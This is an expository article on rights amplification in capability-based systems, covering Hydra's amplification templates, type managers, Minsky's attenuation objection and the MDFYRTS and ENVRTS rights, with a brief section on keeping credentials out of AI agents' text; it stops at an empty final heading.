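# Deliberate rights amplification in capability systems, from Hydra and KeyKOS to sealed credentials for AI agents

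## Capabilities, rights and the type manager's problem

Capability systems are operating systems and programming languages in which a program can act on an object only by presenting an unforgeable reference to it. Some of them support rights amplification, which lets a program that holds two things together gain a right that neither gives alone. Designers in the 1970s wanted amplification because they hoped to build operating systems largely out of ordinary user programs. A program that manages the mailboxes of a message service, for example, has to open mailboxes that its users may hold and pass around but may not open. The usual capability rules make this awkward because they let rights shrink, but never grow, as programs pass references along.

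### Capabilities and capability lists

A capability is an unforgeable reference to one object, together with the rights its holder may exercise on it. *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, the opening chapter of a textbook on capability machines, describes a capability as a data structure containing a unique identifier for the object and a list of rights, such as read and write for a segment (a contiguous block of memory) or send and receive for a message port. To add a record to a file, a program calls the file system's put operation and supplies its capability for the file. The identifier selects the file, and the rights list determines whether the program may perform the put.

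*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that, when presented, proves the presenter may access the object. If a program could edit a capability's bits, it could change the object identifier in it and reach anything in the system. The kernel therefore keeps each program's capabilities in a protected capability list, or C-list, and the program refers to them by position. The program can copy entries, delete them and pass them to other programs, but it cannot forge one.

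Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system. Other groups soon took up the idea, as *Early Capability Architectures* describes. MIT built the first working capability system on a small PDP-1 computer. In *Dynamic protection structures* (1969), Lampson described a more general scheme for a machine at the Berkeley Computer Corporation, in which capabilities were protected names that programs could move around but not alter. Cambridge University's CAP computer and Carnegie Mellon's Hydra operating system followed in the early 1970s.

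Most programmers have used something close to a capability, the Unix file descriptor. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that copy one file to another. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" passes cp two strings. cp must look these up in the user's file system, so it has to run with the power to open anything the user can open. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens both files and passes cat two file descriptors, small numbers that stand for open files. cat needs only those descriptors for the job, although on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with the user's full powers. A file descriptor both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it, and a capability system extends that arrangement to every object.

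The alternative is to keep the rights with the object. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) derives both arrangements from one table, the access matrix, which has a row for each program or user, a column for each object, and the permitted actions in the cells. The textbook chapter fills in such a matrix for three users. In the column for the object Mailbox10, Fred and Molly may send, and Sandy may send and receive. That column, stored with the mailbox, is an access control list. Fred's row, which lets him read and write one file, read another, exert some control over a process, and send to Mailbox10, is his capability list. With access control lists, Fred can name any object and the system then looks him up in that object's list, whereas with capabilities he can name only objects for which he already holds a capability.

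Access control lists and capabilities also differ in how people share access. The chapter compares an access control list to a bank's register of people allowed into a safe deposit box, and a capability to the key. The owner can give a friend the key without visiting the bank, but getting back every copy is harder.

Attenuation is passing on a capability with fewer rights than one holds. If Sandy's capability is the pair (Mailbox10, {send, receive}), she can make the weaker pair (Mailbox10, {send}) and give it to Molly. In general, a holder of (o, R) can produce (o, R′) for any subset R′ of R. Dennis and Van Horn's design already had an instruction that copied a capability into a subordinate program's list with stated access rights. The Magic Number Machine, a capability computer that a University of Chicago group began in 1967 and never finished, had an instruction that produced a version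 of a capability with reduced rights.

No ordinary operation adds rights to a reference. Molly cannot add "receive" to the one Sandy gave her, and neither can anyone she passes it to, so Sandy can give it to people she hardly trusts.

### Permission and authority

Much of the argument over amplification depends on the difference between permission and authority. A program's permission is what it may do directly with the capabilities it holds. Its authority is every effect it can cause, including through other programs.

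Miller and Shapiro's example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and the Unix file /etc/passwd, which lists a machine's user accounts. Alice holds a capability to read the file. Bob doesn't, but Alice can send him messages. If Alice's code reads the file and forwards the text, Bob has authority to read the file but not permission. If Alice's code instead forwards only the number of accounts, Bob's authority shrinks to learning that number, even though both programs hold the same capabilities as before.

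An auditor can therefore read permissions at a given instant from the C-lists, but has to know how the programs behave to work out authority. Without that knowledge, the C-lists give only an outer bound. For example, Miller and Shapiro write that an analyst asking whether Bob will ever gain permission to the file gets either a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

The rewritten Alice holds a broad permission and hands out a narrow authority under a rule that its programmer chose. Saltzer and Schroeder list rules of this sort that a user might want, such as allowing access only on weekdays between nine and four, allowing access only to the average of the values in a file, or requiring two users to agree to any change. A fixed set of rights like read and write cannot express these rules, but a program can enforce them if nobody can reach the data except through it.

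### A mailbox that its users cannot open

Hydra's designers wanted this to be the normal way to extend an operating system. *The Hydra System*, a later chapter of the same textbook, explains that adding a facility to a conventional system meant changing the privileged kernel, where any error could bring down the machine. Hydra's kernel was deliberately incomplete, and users could write their own file systems, schedulers and command languages on top of it. Each such facility defines a new type of object. The type manager is the code that implements the type, and only it may access the objects' representation, which is the lower-level data from which they are built.

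In his Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) argued that the kernel should supply capabilities even for new types of object that it does not recognize. Otherwise, every layer of the system would need its own mechanism for storing privileges and passing them on, and users would have to deal with several such mechanisms at once.

A mailbox manager, for example, keeps each mailbox in one segment of memory, which contains the messages, the senders' names and a counter marking the next free slot. Sandy's program requests a new mailbox, gets a reference to it, and gives Fred and Molly attenuated copies that allow only sending. Fred may send a message or pass his reference to a colleague, but he must not be able to read what Molly wrote. When Fred calls the send operation with his reference, the manager has to write his message into the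 segment and advance the counter, which requires rights over the segment that his reference does not give. In the terms above, Fred should have authority to add one message to the segment but no permission on the segment itself.

*The Hydra System* states the general requirement, using a message port as an example. A type manager must be able to create an object, return a capability that identifies it without giving access to its representation, and access that representation itself when someone later presents the capability.

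### Two obvious answers

The simplest design gives users a capability for the segment itself, with full rights. *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts* illustrates this with a shared calendar. The creation routine allocates a segment, sets up the data and returns the segment's capability to the caller as proof of ownership. When the owner later presents it, the calendar code can use it to reach the data.

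The owner can also access the data directly, without calling the calendar code. With the same access to the mailbox, Sandy's program can overwrite the counter by mistake and corrupt the messages. Programs that read the segment directly will break when the manager's author changes the segment's layout. Once Sandy gives Fred a copy of the capability with the rights that the manager needs to send mail, Fred can read Molly's mail.

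Attenuating the capability before handing it out does not help. A capability without the right to write to the segment stops Fred from writing to it, but also stops the manager when Fred presents that capability. Redell explained that one capability cannot suit both the implementing program, which needs nearly complete power over the representation, and its users, who must have none. The designer also cannot give the segment's existing rights a second meaning, such as using "write" to mean "send", because anyone given permission to send would also get permission to write to the segment.

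In the other obvious design, users hold a weak capability and the manager keeps a strong one. When the manager creates a mailbox, it stores a fully privileged capability for the segment in a private table, under the mailbox's identifier, and returns a weakened copy to the user. When a user presents the weak copy, the manager looks up the identifier and uses its own strong capability.

This design works, and early systems used versions of it. In Lampson's 1971 model, a file handler requests a new object name from the system, receives owner access to that object, and records the name in its private tables with details such as the disk address. When a read request arrives, the handler checks the caller's rights in the access matrix. In MIT's PDP-1 system, a user's capability contained a six-bit number, called the transmitted word, which the code managing the objects used to find the right data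 structure. Each manager could therefore handle only 64 objects, which was apparently acceptable on a machine that served five typewriters.

Redell called the table "reasonable, if somewhat clumsy", which seems a fair description of how it works. The table grows with every mailbox, and every call begins with a search. The table also interferes with automatic deletion. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, the system deleted an object once the last capability for it had gone, but the manager's table holds a capability for every mailbox, so the system could not delete a mailbox until the manager removed its entry. Redell also noted that a program handed an unfamiliar reference has no direct way to find out the object's type. The kernel still treats the user's reference as a reference to a segment, and only the manager's table shows that the segment is a mailbox, so the program has to ask each manager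 in turn whether the object is one of its own.

The more serious objection is that a manager with a table has standing permission over every mailbox in the system, even during a call that concerns only one of them. If a programming error makes it pick the neighbouring entry, it writes Fred's message to a stranger's mailbox, and the kernel allows the write because the manager holds a capability for that segment. If the manager had rights only over the mailbox that Fred had just handed it, the kernel would stop the same mistake. Miller and Shapiro's principle of least authority, under which a program should have only the authority its task requires, therefore counts against the table, however well the look-up performs.

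Redell also considered a way to avoid the table, which at least two earlier systems had used. Each mailbox can be a small protected program that holds the strong capability for its own segment only, while users hold only the right to call the program. This removes both the table and the excess privilege. It works very well for sending and receiving but becomes awkward when an operation involves two objects. When one mailbox is merged into another, the first mailbox's program has full access to its own segment but only an ordinary user's reference to the second mailbox, so it cannot access the second segment directly. Redell thought operations on a single object were by far the most common case, but he easily found exceptions, such as copying one file to another.

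The remaining option is amplification. The manager holds no standing permission over any mailbox and regains the missing rights when a user hands it a reference. The reference determines which mailbox the manager may open. The manager opens it with something only the manager holds, which is a template in Hydra and the means of undoing a seal in other designs. Redell regarded this power as very dangerous if loosely granted. A program that could amplify any capability for a segment could open every other program's segments as well as its own mailboxes, and the layer that provides segments cannot tell an honest mailbox manager from a dishonest one.

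### Agents, tools and credentials

AI agents raise a similar question about who may hold a thing and who may open it. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, often called a harness, gives it a task and a description of each available tool, such as one that searches a mailbox or runs a command. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A tool may also start a subagent, another run of a model with its own instructions and tools, which reports back in text. Tools that reach outside services need credentials, typically a password, an API key or an access token. Many of these are plain strings, and anyone who reads one can copy it and use every right the service attached to it. A kernel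 stops a program from treating its capabilities as data, but a key that appears in the model's text has no such protection, and the model can repeat it in a tool call or pass it to a subagent. If the harness keeps the key and attaches it only when the tool runs, the model has authority over the service without holding the credential, much as Bob could read the accounts file through Alice.

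## What counts as rights amplification

Rights amplification occurs when a program combines a capability for an object with a second item that matches the object to get a capability with rights that neither carried. In the mailbox example, the capability is Fred's send-only reference to Mailbox10, and the second item is whatever the manager keeps for opening mailboxes. Together they let the manager read and write the mailbox's segment. Neither is enough alone, because Fred's reference lacks that right and the manager's item does not identify a particular mailbox.

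In symbols, let D(S) be the set of (object, right) pairs that a program holding the items in S can obtain using only the underlying system's operations. Two ordinary capabilities c and m give no more rights together than they give separately, so D({c, m}) = D({c}) ∪ D({m}). Amplification occurs when D({c, m}) contains a pair that is in neither D({c}) nor D({m}). If c is Fred's reference and m is the manager's item, the extra pairs are the rights to read and write Mailbox10's segment.

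Rights amplification assumes that "more rights" has a clear meaning, and a designer has to ensure that it does. Cohen and Jefferson's *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* explains that each Hydra capability carried its rights as 24 bits, one for each right. The designers made rights monotonic, meaning that gaining a right never restricted the holder. If a right could restrict its holder, removing it would make the capability stronger, and nobody could safely weaken a capability by removing bits. A program that stored a copy of a capability could supply a mask, and the kernel kept only the rights present in both the original and the mask, so a mask could never add a right. Adding rights therefore required a separate mechanism, which Hydra attached to procedure calls. Under certain circumstances, a capability passed to a procedure had greater rights inside the procedure than it had for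 the caller.

C2 Wiki's *Rights Amplification*, an unsigned page on a programmers' wiki, has a looser definition, in which bringing two or more authorities together creates a new one. If authority means every effect a program can cause, that definition covers too much. A program that can read a file and send data over a network connection can publish the file, which neither capability would allow alone. The program has a new power, but its rights over the file and the connection are the same as before.

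### Five test cases

Calling a service that acts for you is not rights amplification. If Alice reads the accounts file for Bob and forwards him the text, he gains authority but no permission. If she gives him her capability for the file, he gains permission, but only because she already had that right and passed it on.

A service that takes a weak reference and returns a strong one is harder to classify. The answer depends on what Miller and Shapiro call the frame of reference, the boundary between the base system that creates the rules and the programs that run under them. If the service is an ordinary program with a table of strong capabilities, it has only handed over a capability it already held. If the service belongs to the base system, the caller's access to it is the second item, and the exchange is amplification. Some programming languages supply the second item this way, as an object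 that its holder calls.

**A Unix set-user-ID program** is not amplification either. When a program file carries the set-user-ID mark, a process that runs it has the powers of the file's owner instead of those of the person who started it. The passwd command traditionally uses this to let ordinary users change their own passwords in a file that only the administrator may write to. The process has the administrator's powers even if the user names no object, so they cannot come from matching an item with something the user presented. Because the process has these powers over every file on the machine, set-user-ID programs easily become confused deputies, which use their own authority on an object chosen by a caller who had no right to it.

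Hydra had a narrower arrangement of this kind. Cohen and Jefferson describe procedures that held their own capabilities. A user who could only run such a procedure could not reach those capabilities. Each call ran in a fresh environment containing the procedure's capabilities and those the caller passed in. A procedure could therefore keep access to a few listed objects across calls without amplification.

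**Decrypting a file with a key** fails the test on its own, although it looks more like amplification because the reader needs both the encrypted file and the key. Miller and Shapiro treat data differently from capabilities because access to data depends on knowledge, not permission. If Alice can work out which integer she wants, she can have it, whether it is 3 or someone else's private key. A decrypted file is also just a long number, so Alice learns something by decrypting it but gains no right over any object.

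Programmers can still build amplification out of encryption. If the decrypted text is a password that a service accepts, Alice has gained access to the service. In the capability language E, sealing is distinct from encryption. According to C2 Wiki, E encrypts a sealed message only when it crosses to another machine. The message may contain capabilities, so opening it can give the reader new rights as well as new information.

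Opening a bank vault that needs two keys counts as rights amplification if one person holds both, because neither key opens the vault alone. It doesn't count if two officers each keep one key and turn them at the same time, because they exercise the right to open the vault jointly and neither officer gains that right.

Saltzer and Schroeder call the two-key arrangement separation of privilege. In a passage that the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005) reproduces, their examples are safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. They add that systems with "user-extendible protected data types" usually depend on the same principle, so they already saw the type manager's problem as a case of two keys. The safe-deposit box is the closer analogy because the customer's key selects one box, while the bank's key works with many boxes but opens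 none by itself.

**A program that exploits a bug** usually fails the test for rights amplification. Suppose a kernel fault lets a program forge a capability by writing one it never received into its own C-list. The program's permission has grown, but it broke the system's rules, and D(S) includes only what those rules allow.

A fault in the matching can produce real amplification. If the kernel compares type numbers carelessly, the calendar manager's item may open mailboxes too. By combining two things it holds, the manager then gains a right that neither gives alone. This is accidental amplification, a gain in permission or authority that nobody specified and that arises from how components or resources are combined.

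### When amplification counts as designed

Designed amplification works through an explicit mechanism, and the system's builder decides who can use it, under what conditions and with what result. It has to meet four conditions:

1. The program holds the second item explicitly, not by default.
2. The item works only on an object that someone has presented.
3. The combination yields a stated set of rights.
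4. An auditor can list the item's holders.

Without explicit holding, attenuation would achieve nothing. If every program started with the means to open mailboxes, Fred's send-only reference would be as good as a full one. The builder must deliberately give that means only to the mailbox manager.

Amplification requires someone to present an object. The private table of strong capabilities therefore doesn't count, because it gives the manager access to every mailbox at all times. Set-user-ID programs don't meet the requirement either.

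When the resulting rights are stated in advance, a reviewer can see the most that any single use can grant. The mailbox manager has to read and write the segment but does not need the right to destroy it. The mechanism should not let the manager choose its rights at the time of the call.

The last condition is hard to meet when the second item is ordinary data. An auditor can search the C-lists to find out who has an item stored in them, but copies of an encryption key can be anywhere. C2 Wiki's example with signed certificates has the same weakness. Alice signs one certificate saying that anyone who needs to know about Foo also needs to know about Bar, and another saying that John needs to know about Foo. Together they give John a right to know about Bar, which neither gives him alone. This is amplification, and Alice has stated its result exactly. But anyone can copy a certificate, so no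 list of holders can be complete. Alice may not mind, since her rule helps only people who can also show a right to know about Foo.

Even in a C-list, the search result is accurate only at the time of the search. If a holder can copy the item to other programs, more programs can come to hold it, so the builder has to prevent copying or trust the holders not to do it. The four conditions also don't determine what the manager does with its new rights. A mailbox manager that meets all of them could still forward Molly's mail to Fred.

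### The attenuation principle

Some computer scientists objected to amplification even in its designed form. Under the attenuation principle, which Peter Denning stated in 1976, rights should only shrink as programs pass them on. Naftaly Minsky argued from this principle against amplification, and in *An Operation-Control Scheme for Authorization in Computer Systems* (1978) he set out another way to assign rights. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

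1. Anyone who passes on a capability with few rights relies on its recipients being unable to do more with it than those rights allow.
2. To protect that reliance, a capability must never carry more rights after a program passes it on than it did before.
3. When a type manager amplifies a capability, it ends up with more rights than the caller had.
4. Type managers can do their work without amplification.

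If all four are true, a system should not include amplification.

Nobody disputes that the manager ends up with more rights than its caller, since Cohen and Jefferson describe Hydra's mechanism in those terms. The premise about reliance is also reasonable. If rights can only shrink, Sandy can look at the rights in Fred's send-only reference and work out the worst that anyone who later gets it could do. With amplification, she also has to know which programs hold a matching item, because Fred can pass his reference to any of them, and that program can then open her mailbox. Sandy did not choose these programs and may never have heard of them.

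### Minsky's alternative

Minsky aimed his scheme at more than type managers. He found the access control used in operating systems inadequate for databases and information systems, which have more complicated rules about who may do what. He presented operation control as a natural extension of access control and claimed that it expresses policies, especially complex ones, more naturally and efficiently. He had written an earlier version, titled "An Activator-based protection scheme", in July 1976.

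Access control attaches rights to objects. Under operation control, rights attach to operations instead, so a program has permission to perform a particular operation on any operands that satisfy stated conditions. In the mailbox example, the manager would have permission to add a message to any mailbox for which its caller presents a send reference. The call would not change the rights in Fred's reference, so the attenuation principle would strictly hold.

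This has two advantages over amplification. The manager's power over mailboxes appears among its permissions, where a reviewer can see it. The call also never produces a stronger capability for Mailbox10. An amplifying manager gets such a capability and, unless the system prevents it, can store it or pass it to another program after Fred's call ends.

The effect is much the same, though. The manager can't use its permission to add messages until someone supplies a mailbox, and Fred's reference alone does not let him write to the segment. Together, the permission and the reference allow the segment to be changed. Operation control avoids creating a capability with enlarged rights, but it still combines a permission that covers a whole type with a reference that selects a single object. If the designer drops the requirement for a caller's reference, the manager can act on any mailbox at any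 time, which is the same excess privilege that counted against the private table.

### Counting the manager's power from the start

Defenders of amplification can reply that the manager's power hasn't grown if one counts its power over the type from the beginning. Suppose T is the set of all mailboxes and G is the set {read, write}. Once the manager receives its opening item, it might eventually obtain any right in T × G, since anyone might present any mailbox. When Fred presents Mailbox10, the manager's current permission grows from nothing to {Mailbox10} × G. Those rights were already in T × G, so the call makes them actual without expanding the set of rights the manager could obtain.

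A principle from Miller and Shapiro supports this reply: "Permission is relative to a frame of reference. Authority is invariant." If the kernel alone is the base system, the mailbox manager is one more program, and its permission increases during the call. If the kernel and the manager together form the base, "send" is something Fred may do to a mailbox, and no program's permission changes when he does it. The same messages end up in the segment under either description.

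The dispute is therefore over how to read the second premise, that a capability must never carry more rights after a program passes it on. If the premise limits permission, it forbids amplification outright, because the manager ends up with a stronger reference than the caller passed. If it limits authority, it forbids only an increase in what the recipient could do overall, and the manager's authority over mailboxes has not increased. Miller and Shapiro find the same ambiguity in Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which could mean least permission or least authority, and they think the difference is enormous.

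The authority reading seems better, since Sandy cares who can read her mail, not which bits are set in a reference. But she still has to trust the manager. Miller and Shapiro point out that an analysis based only on the arrangement of permissions treats every program as hostile. On that assumption, Sandy has to expect the manager to open any mailbox it is shown and reveal the contents. She gets a better guarantee only by considering the manager's code, for example by checking that its send operation adds a message and returns nothing else.

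Counting power this way also means that defenders of amplification cannot claim it reduces the manager's total authority over mailboxes that people may eventually present, because a manager with a private table of strong capabilities has the same limit, T × G. The advantage of amplification is that it reduces the permission the manager has at any given moment. This helps protect against a programming error that picks the wrong mailbox, but it is less effective against a dishonest manager, which can wait for people to present the mailboxes it targets.

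The reply also depends on the words "from the start". Suppose Sandy hands out send-only references to her mailbox, and a year later the system's builder gives a second program the item that opens mailboxes. The second program's authority has grown, and every reference already in circulation now exposes her mail to that program, which she could not have counted when she shared the mailbox. Listing the item's holders that day would have helped her only if the builder had also fixed who could receive it later.

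## Amplification templates in Hydra

Hydra ran on C.mmp, a machine that connected up to sixteen minicomputers to one shared memory. Hydra solved the type manager's problem with templates. A template is stored in a C-list beside the capabilities but does not refer to any particular object. An amplification template turns a capability for an object of a given type, with specified rights, into a capability for the same object with other specified rights. A mailbox manager on Hydra would hold an amplification template for mailboxes and use it on whichever mailbox Fred presented.

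The idea of rights amplification goes back to Anita Jones. Cohen and Jefferson cite her 1973 Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Protection in Programmed Systems*, for it. Wulf, Levin and Harbison, three of Hydra's builders, credit her in their 1981 book *HYDRA/C.mmp* with the insight that led to the system's protection structure. Jones also co-wrote *HYDRA* (Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, 1974), which described the kernel after about nine months of operation.

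### Objects, types and rights

Every Hydra object has a name, a type and a representation. The name is a 64-bit number that no other object ever receives. The representation has a data part and a C-list, which contains capabilities for other objects. In many capability systems only running programs had C-lists. Hydra gave one to every object, so a programmer could build new kinds of object out of existing ones. For example, a mailbox could keep a counter in its data part and a capability for each message in its C-list.

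Types are objects too. A mailbox's type field contains the name of an object called MAILBOX, whose own type is TYPE. A programmer defines a new type by creating another object of type TYPE, so the kernel doesn't need a list of types in advance. The C-list of MAILBOX contains capabilities for the manager's procedures, such as send and receive. Users can call these procedures through any mailbox they hold, without a capability for MAILBOX itself.

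Of the 24 rights bits in a capability, sixteen are generic, meaning the same for every object because all objects have the same structure. GETRTS and PUTRTS, for example, let a program read and write the data part, while LOADRTS and STORTS let it copy capabilities out of the C-list and into it. The other eight bits are auxiliary rights, and each type manager decides what they mean for its own type. The kernel compares these bits without interpreting them. Fred's capability for Mailbox10 would have an auxiliary bit for sending but neither GETRTS nor LOADRTS, so he could not read the mailbox's contents. Cohen and Jefferson compare this with systems such as James Morris's, in which a type manager seals an object before giving it to a user. In Hydra, the type manager seals an object by removing the generic rights from the user's capability and unseals it through amplification.

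In 1974 Wulf and colleagues described a case that ordinary file permissions handle badly. A researcher wants to share an annotated bibliography, but some of his notes concern papers by his colleagues, and anyone who can read the file can read the notes. In Hydra he can define a new type, BIBLIO, whose objects each contain one capability for an ordinary file. He writes procedures to update a bibliography, print it, print it without annotations and erase it, and gives each procedure its own auxiliary right. A colleague with only the right to print without annotations has no right to read the file. The printing procedure gets the right to read the file for the length of the call and leaves out the notes.

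### Three kinds of template

Hydra used templates to create objects, check arguments and amplify rights. All three kinds of template name a type, but they differ in their other fields and in who should have them.

| Template | Fields besides the type | What it does | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | New rights | Creates an object of the type and returns a capability with the new rights | Anyone, once the manager has removed the dangerous rights, or only the manager |
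| Parameter | Required rights | Checks that a capability has the right type and at least the required rights | Anyone |
| Amplification | Required rights and new rights | Makes the same check, then produces a capability with the new rights | The type manager only |

A program can make a template for mailboxes only if its capability for the MAILBOX object includes the auxiliary right TMPLRTS. A fresh creation template grants every right, so before publishing the template, the manager removes the rights that give direct access to the representation. If new mailboxes need setting up, the manager can instead keep the template private and offer a procedure that creates a mailbox, initializes it and returns a restricted capability.

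Publishing an amplification template would undo the restrictions on every capability of its type. Type managers should therefore keep their templates private, and the kernel never gives out amplification templates for its own types. For instance, a user who schedules a process can start and stop it but cannot load capabilities from its C-list, because the process may be running someone else's proprietary procedure. An amplification template for processes would give the user access to that procedure's private objects.

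Wulf and colleagues' 1981 book shows how a builder keeps amplification templates from leaking, using the example of a Box, an object that holds one capability and has Deposit and Withdraw procedures. A setup program creates the new type and all three kinds of template. It puts amplification templates directly into the C-lists of the two procedures and returns only the creation template, the parameter template and a capability for the Box TYPE object. The builder can publish the two returned templates but must keep the TYPE capability private, because anyone who obtained it could make a new amplification template or take one from the procedures stored in the TYPE object. An auditor checking who can open boxes therefore has to search for capabilities to the TYPE object as well as for amplification templates. If the builder keeps the TYPE capability in a private catalogue, the security of every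 box depends on the security of that catalogue.

### What happens in a call

To call a procedure, a program names it and supplies a list of capabilities, each with a mask that says which rights to pass on. The kernel then does the following:

1. It creates a local name space, or LNS, an object whose C-list defines what the called procedure can reach, and copies the procedure's own capabilities into it.
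2. It works through the parameter and amplification templates in the procedure's C-list, taking one argument for each and removing the rights that the caller's mask excludes.
3. It compares the argument's type with the template's type and checks that the remaining rights include all the required ones.
4. For a parameter template, it puts the masked capability in the matching slot of the LNS. For an amplification template, it puts in a capability for the same object with the template's new rights.
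5. If any argument fails the check, it destroys the LNS and reports to the caller that the call failed.

Suppose a caller passes a capability (o, R) for object o with rights R, and the mask is M. The rights available to the procedure are then A = R ∩ M. An amplification template (T, Q, N) specifies a type T, required rights Q and new rights N. If o has type T and Q ⊆ A, the procedure receives (o, N), apart from a few rights that the kernel treats specially. N replaces A, so the procedure's rights may be a superset of the caller's, a subset, or entirely different.

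The type check has to come before the rights check because auxiliary bits mean different things for different types. For example, the second auxiliary bit might allow receiving if the object is a mailbox and writing if it is a file. A manager can require several bits at once. The 1981 book suggests two designs for a file system's update operation, one with a separate update right and one that requires both the read and write rights.

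The caller's capability does not change during the call. When the procedure returns, the kernel erases the LNS and the stronger capability in it. The caller gets that capability only if the procedure deliberately returns it or stores it somewhere the caller can reach. Hydra also had a kernel operation, Merge, that let a program apply a template in its own LNS directly to a capability.

### Appending to a Datafile

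Cohen and Jefferson work through a call to the procedure Datafile-Append. A Datafile is a file whose C-list contains capabilities for smaller objects, such as the kernel's Data objects, which are simple containers for data. Datafile-Append takes a Datafile and a Data object and appends the object's contents to the file.

The procedure's C-list contains a capability for the memory page that holds its code, a parameter template for the Data object and an amplification template for the Datafile. The second auxiliary right serves as the append right because the amplification template requires it. The new rights the template grants are those the procedure needs to work on the file's representation. The paper's diagram of the call includes LOADRTS, STORTS and KILLRTS, for loading, storing and deleting capabilities, and GETRTS and PUTRTS, for data.

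Suppose a user has a capability for a Datafile D with the append right (the second auxiliary right) but without LOADRTS or PUTRTS, so she cannot reach the Data objects that make up the file. When she passes D to Datafile-Append, the kernel confirms that D is a Datafile and that her capability includes the append right. It then puts a capability for D with the new rights into the procedure's LNS, so the procedure can load the file's parts and add to them. If her capability had only the right to read D through the manager, the kernel would reject the call before any of the procedure's code ran. It would also reject a mailbox with the same auxiliary bit set, because a mailbox is not a Datafile.

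### Rights that amplification cannot restore

A caller who wants to protect an object normally removes rights from a capability before passing it on. If amplification were unlimited, the type manager could restore any right the caller had removed. Hydra's designers therefore exempted a few rights from amplification, chiefly MDFYRTS, the right to modify an object, and ENVRTS, the right to let a capability leave its environment. The procedure receives an exempt right only if both the caller's argument and the template include it. With P as the set of exempt rights, the full result of a successful match is (o, N \ (P \ A)).

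Every kernel operation that changes an object requires MDFYRTS as well as the specific right for that change. Writing to the data part takes both PUTRTS and MDFYRTS. Fred's send-only capability for Mailbox10 must therefore include MDFYRTS, even though that right alone doesn't let him change anything. If the manager's template gives {GETRTS, PUTRTS, MDFYRTS} in exchange for the send right, the manager can write Fred's message into the mailbox. If Fred removes MDFYRTS when he calls, the manager still gets GETRTS and PUTRTS but not MDFYRTS, so it cannot write anything. The template in the Box example requires the modify right, so a call without it fails immediately instead of giving the manager a capability that lacks a right it needs.

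Cohen and Jefferson explain the purpose of MDFYRTS with the example of a procedure called Datafile-List. A user urgently needs a printed listing of a Datafile that took her a long time to build, but she hears that a bug in Datafile-List may fill the file with zeros. She can't safely copy it first, because Datafile-Copy belongs to the same type manager and may have the same bug. Removing PUTRTS from her capability would not help, since the template could restore it, but she can remove MDFYRTS, which the template cannot restore. She can then call Datafile-List and get her listing, and the kernel will refuse any attempt to overwrite the file.

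This protection also covers the file's parts. When a program loads a capability through another one that lacks MDFYRTS, the kernel removes MDFYRTS from the loaded capability too. The user doesn't need to know that her Datafile consists of separate Data objects. Her guarantee fails only if Datafile-List already has another capability for the file, or for part of it, that includes MDFYRTS.

The restriction also prevents harmless changes. Compacting the file before printing it would speed up later calls, but without MDFYRTS, Datafile-List can only compact a copy. Its programmer could require MDFYRTS, but then each caller would have to decide whether to trust the procedure with that right. The builders of Hydra's file system faced the same choice because they wanted to record the date each file was last opened. They made the procedure that opens a file for reading skip this step when the caller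 withholds the right to modify. They also had to avoid taking a lock in that procedure, because operating a lock modifies it. They could do without a lock only because the procedure's one critical step, copying a capability out of the file object, was already an indivisible kernel operation.

In Hydra, a user could not stop a procedure from changing a directory while still allowing it to change the files listed there. Removing the modify right from the directory's capability also removed it from every capability the procedure loaded through that directory.

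A program can use a capability that lacks ENVRTS but cannot store it outside its own LNS. If the caller removes ENVRTS from an argument, the amplified version lacks it too, and the kernel erases that version when the procedure returns. This answers one of the worries behind Minsky's objection, that a type manager might keep its strong capability and use it later. But the caller must remember to remove the right, and the manager can still copy the data into a new object and share that.

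A caller could limit leaks of information by removing rights from the capability for the procedure itself. Cohen and Jefferson give the example of a tax program that might pass its user's financial details to a spy. If the user removes MDFYRTS from her capability for the program, the kernel removes that right from every capability the program brings with it. The program can still fill in the tax form she supplies but cannot write to an object it shares with the spy. Similarly, removing ENVRTS from the capability for an initialization procedure stops it from filling a new Datafile with an object it already shares with someone else. In the actual system, a separate right, UCNFRTS, did part of what the 1975 paper assigns to MDFYRTS.

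### Whether amplification breaches security

Hydra was supposed to let callers control what a procedure could do by choosing which capabilities to pass and with which rights. Its designers knew that amplification seemed to break this promise, but Cohen and Jefferson gave two reasons for not counting it as a breach. First, amplification gives the procedure new rights only to objects that the caller has already passed, so it puts no other objects at risk. Second, any procedure with an amplification template is part of the type manager, which users of the type already have to trust.

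In 1974 Wulf and colleagues made the point about objects with the analogy of a telephone repairman, who has a general right to repair telephones but can't get at a particular one until its owner lets him in. Likewise, BIBLIO's procedures can open any bibliography that someone presents, but they can't access the others.

Amplification can widen the range of objects a procedure can reach, because it is often used to give the procedure the right to follow the capabilities inside an object. When Datafile-Append receives LOADRTS on D, it can reach Data objects that neither it nor its caller could reach before. The claim that amplification does not widen the range is therefore wrong if taken literally. Elsewhere, the same paper describes the limit more carefully as the objects reachable through the arguments. That set may be small for a Datafile but large for a directory, whose C-list can contain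 capabilities for all of a user's files. Anyone who passes a directory to its type manager exposes every file in it, with whatever rights the stored capabilities carry. The defence does show that files outside the directory remain safe, which was not true on an ordinary system.

The argument from trust is sound but limited, because users, like Sandy with her mailbox, may not know which programs they are relying on. A person who passes a Datafile to an ordinary text-formatting program has not chosen to call Datafile-List, but the program may call it for her. Cohen and Jefferson acknowledge this and recommend removing MDFYRTS before calling any procedure that might misbehave. They also accept that a trusted manager can contain errors, and they discuss Datafile-List for that reason. Their defence therefore depends partly on rights, such as MDFYRTS, that amplification cannot restore.

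Amplification also complicated revocation. In the 1975 design, a user could share an object through an alias, a link that she could later break to cut off access. An amplified capability bypassed the alias and referred directly to the object. The designers chose this so that breaking the link halfway through an update would not leave the object inconsistent. Revocation therefore did not affect a call already in progress. A manager that saved its amplified capability could presumably keep using the object after the link was broken. If it gave out its amplification template, anyone with an aliased capability could get around revocation. Aliases were still incomplete in 1975, and according to the 1981 book, Hydra's mechanisms did not address revocation.

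### What it cost and how people used it

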